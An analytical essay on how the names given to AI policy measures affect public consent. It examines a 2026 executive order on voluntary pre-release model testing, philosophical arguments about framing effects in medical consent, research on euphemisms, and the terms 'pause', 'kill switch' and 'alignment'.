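President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains its third section, under which national security agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. The agencies then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model meets the threshold. The government can have access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

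The order calls this framework voluntary, and it uses the same word for companies' cooperation with a new clearinghouse for software flaws. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president had declined to sign an earlier draft, and according to a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the main difference was that the earlier review period was 90 days. If so, the administration kept the word "voluntary" and changed the substance, so the word was probably not what persuaded him to sign.

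Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

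Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework was voluntary "in name only". He returned to the argument in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal website Lawfare, where he also asked which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Others reached the same view separately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's delay as a sign that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

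Which term fits depends on whether one looks at the order or at what officials did.

| Feature of licensing | In the executive order | In practice, June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | None | OpenAI showed the government its plans in advance; no known case of a leading developer refusing |
| Permission before release | None | GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for a broad launch |
| Criteria that applicants can read | Classified benchmark | The administration finished the framework in August and did not publish it |
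| Penalty | None | Export controls removed two models from public access |

"Voluntary framework" is therefore an accurate name for the text of the order. "Licensing" with no qualifier would be wrong, because no statute requires a licence and no developer holds one. An analysis in Just Security, written four days before the action against Anthropic, noted that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress. Even the legal basis for the export controls is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls them a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put AI models on the control list.

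"De facto licensing" describes companies' situation better than "voluntary" does, because it is hard for a company to refuse a request when the government has just forced a competitor's products off the market. But "licensing" makes the system sound more settled than it is, since licensing normally comes with known rules and a right of appeal, and this system has neither. The phrase "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", from Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, is more exact, though less catchy. The evidence also comes from only two companies in one summer. If a leading developer declined the review, released its model and suffered no penalty, "voluntary" would become much more credible.

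Publishing the framework would settle some of this. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain information about it. Some supporters of regulation may also prefer the official name to the accurate one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing while building the benchmark a licensing system would need. If Congress later wanted licensing, it could adopt the benchmark without having had to defend the word "licensing" in 2026.

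### Separating a name from what comes with it

In each of these cases something other than the name changed too, so the history alone can't show how much difference the name made. The United States had a new president and the American institute a new list of tasks, each summit had a new host, and SB 53 dropped most of what companies had fought. Such histories can still show who chose a name and why, and whether it described the contents accurately. The order of events can also sometimes rule out a cause. The American institute's aims changed months before its name did, so the new name can't have caused that change.

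Japan, Canada and other countries also founded AI safety institutes, so researchers could compare countries that kept the word "safety" in the name with those that dropped it. They could track how job applications, budgets and the number of companies that agree to testing changed in each group, then subtract one change from the other, as Kolodinsky and Lusk did with Vermont's food labels. The result would be rough because there are so few institutes and their governments differ in many other ways. Budget papers and emails from the months before a change of name could show whether officials expected to lose money or staff if they kept the old name.

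Experiments on the people who make policy would be more precise. Researchers could send legislative staff the same two-page summary of a bill under randomly assigned titles and ask whether they would recommend the bill. One version might require a "full shutdown capability" and another a "kill switch", with the same explanation of which copies of the model the requirement covers. Asking staff whether the developer could turn off a copy on somebody else's computer would show whether the harsher name also misleads them. The same design would work with AI engineers, the group that Baum and *Reframing the AI Risk* most aimed to persuade.

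## Whether a name can undermine consent and legitimacy

Supporters of a law often say that the public agreed to it, but it is hard to know what people agreed to if many of them would have opposed the law under another name. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly in medicine, where patients must consent to surgery and their answer can depend on how a doctor words the risks.

### Which answer counts

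Jason Hanna's *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011) makes the most sceptical argument. It concerns a patient who agrees to an operation after hearing that 90% of patients survive it, but who would have refused after hearing that 10% die. Hanna reasons as follows:

1. Valid consent waives a right. It makes an operation permissible that would otherwise wrong the patient.
2. People consent to an act under some description of it, and their consent counts only if the description covers what matters morally.
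3. The survival figure and the mortality figure both do this, and they are equally informative.
4. The patient agrees under one description and is disposed to refuse under the other.
5. There are therefore strong grounds for saying that the patient has waived the right, and equally strong grounds for saying that the patient still has it.
6. So the patient's answer can't settle whether the surgeon may operate.

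In a passage quoted by Samuel Director (2024) in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Hanna finds it hard to believe that permission could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked". A patient who would have refused under different wording did still say yes, but unvoiced refusals also matter elsewhere in medicine. If a patient agrees to an operation but would refuse after hearing a fuller description, the consent wasn't properly informed. Hanna also rejects asking what the patient would have chosen if wording had no influence. Since doctors have to word the risks somehow, Hanna suggests, more tentatively, that consent may never have the power people usually think it has to waive rights.

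Luke Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replies that a tendency to reverse one's choice doesn't by itself invalidate consent. Gelinas also doubts the third premise, because two logically equivalent descriptions can leave people with different levels of understanding. If mortality figures tended to confuse patients, the answer they gave after hearing the survival figure would be better informed, which would be a reason to favor it over the other answer.

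Director instead denies that consent has to rest on anything weighty. Suppose a furniture seller truthfully says that 90% of couches of a certain model last more than five years, knowing that this sounds better than saying 10% don't. A customer who buys one has still consented. Director also imagines a waiter who won't bring a salad because the diner would have ordered steak if the waiter had mentioned it. That example is weaker because mentioning the steak would give the diner a new option, whereas the two statements about the couch are equivalent.

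Director concedes that Hanna could use the more plausible principle that consent fails when it depends on something that ought not to matter. But competent adults are often inconsistent, and Director thinks that overriding their decisions because of this is paternalism. This is a good argument for respecting the patient's answer, but whoever chose the wording can still be at fault. On Director's view, a doctor who used a frame to steer a patient into a harmful choice would act wrongly even though the consent was valid.

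### Removing the effect

In *Consent's Been Framed* (2016), Eric Chwang takes a middle position by comparing framing with ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are badly hurt, but someone who agrees to surgery without knowing the risks may not have validly consented. Chwang suggests that the standard is stricter in medicine because the stakes are usually higher and because patients, unlike doctors, can't easily find and judge the facts for themselves.

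The next premise is that framing damages a decision in the same way ignorance does. A patient whose preference changes with the wording isn't reasoning consistently, so their decision is less autonomous. Wherever ignorance invalidates consent, then, a framing effect does too. But when patients are ignorant, doctors inform them rather than conclude that consent is worthless. By the same reasoning, doctors should try to remove framing effects, a process psychologists call debiasing.

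Chwang rejects three easier solutions:

- Doctors could ask whether the patient would have agreed if wording had no influence on them. Nobody can tell, and what medicine requires is actual consent, not a guess about it.
- Doctors could give both figures. But a patient may hold on to whichever comes first, so "90% survival, 10% mortality" and "10% mortality, 90% survival" become two new frames.
- Doctors could look for a neutral format, such as a pie chart. But a patient who notices red more than blue might decide differently if the colours were swapped, and no pair of colours is the neutral one.

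Chwang wants a decision that would stay the same under every wording. Doctors might achieve this by explaining the framing effect to patients. Chwang also cites one study in which advice to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and another in which they disappeared after people listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment.

Director doubts that debiasing works, quoting the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's judgement that there is "little evidence" that teaching people about biases removes them. Blumenthal-Barby's remark is about education, whereas the second study had people write down their reasons, which they could do without learning anything about framing. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Chwang suggests that even if debiasing fails, an honest attempt to explain the framing effect might be enough if the purpose of consent is only to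 give people a fair chance to refuse.

### From patients to citizens

These arguments don't transfer directly to a law. A surgeon needs the consent of one particular person, whereas a law also binds people who voted against it or have never heard of it. Citizens authorize laws through elections, legislatures and occasionally referendums. Surveys don't authorize laws, so a wording effect in a survey can't invalidate a law, only weaken the claim that the public supports it.

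Hanna's concern also doesn't apply to most wording effects in political debate, because the versions differ in content, and people who respond to that difference may be reasoning well. The political scientist James Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence on framing and found isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens generally use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

Legislators have some safeguards against misleading names that surgical patients lack. A bill's opponents will describe it differently, and legislators can read the text before they vote. If the name still misleads them, they can amend or repeal the law, whereas a surgeon can't undo an operation.

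In other respects, citizens are worse off than patients. Both of Chwang's reasons for a strict standard apply to rules for powerful AI systems, since the stakes are high and few voters can check what developers or regulators tell them. Citizens also can't opt out of a law the way a patient can refuse an operation. Director defends framing on the assumption that doctors are trying to steer patients toward what the patients want. Campaigners have no such duty, and voters want incompatible things, so no wording could steer all of them toward their own goals.

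A referendum comes closest to Hanna's case. The ballot uses one wording, and changing it may shift the vote by more than the winning margin. The result is legally valid because only the printed question has legal force, but its legitimacy depends on whether people have good reason to accept it. If the measure won only because its title hid the cost, the losers have a reasonable complaint even if the votes were counted correctly.

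Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law has come to rely more heavily on consent even as unequal power, unequal information and polarization have increased doubts about what consent can justify. A single "yes" from the public, in a poll or even a vote, is therefore a weak foundation for an AI law. The foundation is stronger when people can debate the law openly, understand its text and reverse the decision.

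### Aliases and euphemisms

Oliver Morton objects to renaming geoengineering on grounds of honesty. "Nothing says 'shifty' like using an alias," he told Irvine and Turner. In his view, people adopted the acronym SRM to avoid an off-putting word, but it helps them do so only until they have to explain what the letters stand for. The explanation either includes "also known as geoengineering" or prompts the listener to ask whether SRM is geoengineering. He considers using the acronym this way a waste of time at best and manipulative at worst.

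The history partly supports him, since "solar radiation management" began as a joke title meant to get wary officials to approve a workshop. But his objection is less convincing against Douglas MacMartin, who chose "sunlight reflection methods" because it describes in plain English what the methods do. Unlike the workshop's organizers, who could hardly have told the officials why they picked their title, MacMartin could give his reason to any audience.

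Morton assumes that listeners will notice the alias, but Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, found that they may not. In four studies with 1,906 Americans, the researchers described the same actions in more and less agreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" and "torture". Participants judged the actions more favourably when they read the more agreeable terms, yet rated both kinds of description as largely truthful and clearly different from lies. They also considered speakers who used either kind more moral and trustworthy than liars.

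*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes one pair of statements in which a woman named Emily worked either at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". In the last study, giving some participants facts about the events reduced the effect of the wording but didn't eliminate it. Alexander Walker, who led the research, pointed out that the people and events were fictional and that participants didn't know who was speaking. In politics, people usually know who is speaking, and might discount a flattering term from someone with an interest in it.

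The paired terms also aren't exact synonyms. A plant that only packs sausages is a meat processing plant but not a slaughterhouse, so some participants may have judged the work differently because they pictured something milder. This makes the result less clear evidence of irrationality, but it is just as worrying, because a speaker who knows that listeners will picture something milder than the truth can mislead them without saying anything false.

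People who catch a speaker lying trust that speaker less, which gives speakers a reason to be accurate. That penalty disappears if nobody notices that a term is misleading. People who don't notice won't complain either, so a lack of complaints about a name is poor evidence that the public understood and accepted what it referred to. Morton's practical warning that an alias makes its user look shifty then applies much less, but the moral objection is stronger because the people misled can't defend themselves.

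Political opponents have a motive to expose such terms, and loaded language can make the other side trust a speaker less. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) extended the work to eight experiments with 4,828 participants. Some compared partisan phrases, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", with a plain description of the same changes, "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Partisans thought speakers who used their own side's language were more trustworthy and open-minded than speakers who used the plain version. They thought speakers who used the other side's language were untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. The partisan descriptions also widened disagreement about the events themselves. An AI campaigner who tests a name only on supporters could therefore choose one that makes opponents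 stop listening.

There is little evidence on how people feel when they discover this kind of influence. Director cites interviews with 21 consumers, most of whom didn't mind being nudged toward healthy behaviour by someone with good intentions. But some said they wouldn't like to find out that somebody had led them to a decision without their knowledge. Director concludes that doctors needn't disclose their use of frames unless better evidence shows that concealment damages trust. Waiting for that evidence would be risky for a government or an AI company, which many people already distrust.

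### Names that correct a misunderstanding

A name influences people even if nobody chose it carefully. If Chwang is right that even the colours of a pie chart can sway a patient, no name is neutral either. A name that specialists adopt without thinking about the public can mislead as badly as one invented by a marketing department. For example, "genomics" misled students who knew little about genetics, and they classed it with genetic modification.

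Reginald Boersma's favourite example of a good name change is the MRI scan. As he told Resource, the magazine of Wageningen University, the scan is a medical use of nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique from physics and chemistry. Doctors feared that the word "nuclear" would put patients off, so they called it "magnetic resonance imaging", which emphasizes what the machine does.

Doctors dropped "nuclear" from the scan's name to make patients less afraid, as a euphemism would, but the fear would have rested on a mistake. The word refers here to the nuclei of atoms in the body, which respond to a magnetic field, and the scan doesn't expose the patient to radioactivity. Learning why the doctors dropped the word therefore gives a patient no new reason to refuse, as it would if they had dropped it to hide a dose of radiation. Boersma gives no figures on whether patients had been refusing scans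 or whether the new name changed their minds, so the example illustrates a principle about consent more than it proves that the name had an effect.

Boersma proposes that experts and members of the public create names together. Experts tend to choose names that help them talk to one another and may not notice what the words suggest to others. Joint panels could report those associations before a name spreads. The US Department of Agriculture collected comments before it settled on "bioengineered", but panels would be more demanding, because people who write to an agency usually know the subject already.

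The proposal is easier to apply to a technique than to a law. Experts can say whether genomics inserts genes, so a panel can find out which name leads people to the right answer. Part of the dispute over an AI law is about what the law would do. Supporters of licensing may see it as a safety check, while opponents see it as a barrier that protects large companies from small ones. A panel chosen by either side could approve a name that the other side considers propaganda. The panel would need to include opponents of the measure, and they would have to agree that the name describes it fairly.

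### Whether discussion removes the effect

Discussion among citizens might reduce the effect of framing on a public decision, as debiasing is supposed to do for a patient's decision. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested experimentally how conversation changes the effect of a frame people have already received from an elite source, such as a politician. The effect persisted when the conversation included only a shared perspective but disappeared when it included conflicting ones.

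The second result comes close to what Chwang asks for, since people's opinions no longer depended on which frame they had received. It doesn't show that those opinions were well informed, because a group can agree on a mistake. The first result suggests a risk for public consultations, because if all the participants have heard the same description, discussion may not remove its effect.

A British consultation on geoengineering in 2010 may be an example. The Natural Environment Research Council, which funds research, wanted to know what people thought about the ethics of studying the technology. About 85 people took part in events in Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall, and some of them met again in Southampton. One of the main conclusions of Ipsos MORI's report, *Experiment Earth?* (2010), was that people thought better of a technology when it seemed natural.

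Corner, Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in a paper also titled *Experiment Earth?*, examined the materials and recordings and suspected that some of that impression of naturalness came from the organizers themselves. Organizers and experts repeatedly called machines that capture carbon dioxide "artificial trees", and told participants that releasing sulphur particles was "no different to a volcano". At the last event, one woman said she had worried that the particles were "not very natural" until scientists explained that "obviously they were natural". She said their explanation included the volcano comparison.

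Corner and colleagues found other frames as well:

- The first event concentrated on the advantages and drawbacks of nine technologies. Formal discussion of ethics began only at the second, so participants compared methods before anybody asked them whether people should alter the climate at all.
- One expert asked whether it wasn't worth doing research now in case life got so bad that people needed an emergency solution. It is hard to answer no to that question.
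- The materials listed the need for political will as a disadvantage of cutting emissions, which implied that geoengineering would need less of it.
- An artist's picture showed carbon-capture machines among wind turbines beside a motorway, in a world where everything else looked normal.

Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much these choices changed the results. Other research also finds that naturalness affects how people judge risks, so participants would probably have raised it without prompting. Most participants never endorsed the sulphur particles, so the volcano comparison didn't win them over. It may even have reduced support, because an Icelandic volcano was disrupting air travel across northern Europe at the time. When Corner and Pidgeon later tested similar phrases in an experiment, the wording accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

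Still, the events were meant to find out what people thought, and the woman's remark repeated a judgement that scientists had just given her. Corner and Pidgeon were both involved in the exercise they criticized. Pidgeon had sat on the steering group, Corner had recorded a film for the second event, and with Parkhill they considered the exercise a success overall. Organizers of a similar event on AI could describe a proposal differently to different groups and see whether their conclusions differed, or ask critics of the proposal to write half the material.

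### Three tests for a name

The arguments and experiments above suggest three questions to ask about a name for an AI measure, though none of the philosophers or researchers proposes them as a set.

1. Does the name, together with the short description that usually goes with it, state correctly what will be done, who decides and at what cost? No phrase of two words can convey all of this, so a name fails only if it leads people to a wrong answer. It can be true of a document and still fail in practice, as "voluntary framework" arguably does.
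2. Could the people who use the name openly give their reason for choosing it? MacMartin could. Someone who chose a name because listeners wouldn't realize what it meant could not.
3. Does support survive a full explanation? This is Chwang's requirement in a form that a pollster can measure.

To apply the third test, researchers could give two groups different names for the same measure and ask whether they support it. They would then tell both groups what the measure does, who enforces it, what it costs and what its critics say, and ask again. The name passes if support persists and is similar in both groups. People like to stay consistent with their first answer, so another group should see a name and the explanation but answer only once, at the end.

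**"Pause"** is accurate for a halt with a fixed end, such as the six months proposed in 2023. It is less accurate for a halt that lasts until somebody proves AI safe, which might never happen. "Conditional ban" would be a fairer name for that. The word "pause" and most of its usual descriptions also leave out who could end the halt and what people would lose in the meantime. An advocate who says "pause" because they expect development to resume can openly give that reason, but one who wants a permanent ban and says "pause" because it polls better can't. Support held up in YouGov's experiment after a sentence of criticism, but one sentence is far from a full explanation. In AIPI's poll, support for a temporary ban fell sharply once voters could choose mandatory safety measures instead.

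The main problem with **"kill switch"** is that it leaves out who controls the switch. Voters might trust a developer but not a government with the power to shut a system down, or the reverse. In AIPI's poll, Democrats favored tests run by companies much more than tests run by the Trump administration's experts. The phrase also suggests that one action stops every copy of a system. That became misleading in the dispute over California's SB 1047 once the bill no longer covered downloaded copies, and opponents who kept using the phrase should have mentioned the limit. Where a bill does create such a power, both supporters and opponents can defend the phrase because its bluntness makes the power hard to miss. AIPI's question about a guaranteed "off switch" used a gentler term and didn't describe the drawbacks, so the result can't show whether people would still support a "kill switch" after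 an explanation.

**"Alignment"** has to be judged separately as the name of a research field and as a description of a product. As the name of a field, it tells the public little, but it doesn't promise much either. MIRI reportedly shortened "value alignment" because the longer name made the task sound too narrow, a reason anybody could state openly. A company that calls its model "aligned" is claiming a result, and the word leaves out whose intentions the model follows, who checked and how often it failed. If the company chose the word because it sounds safer than "usually follows instructions", it couldn't comfortably say so. Nobody has measured whether people would still support alignment research, or trust an "aligned" product, after learning what the word covers. A company could make its claim easier to judge by adding the missing details, for example that the model refused to help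 with a cyber-attack in 97 of 100 attempts by outside testers.
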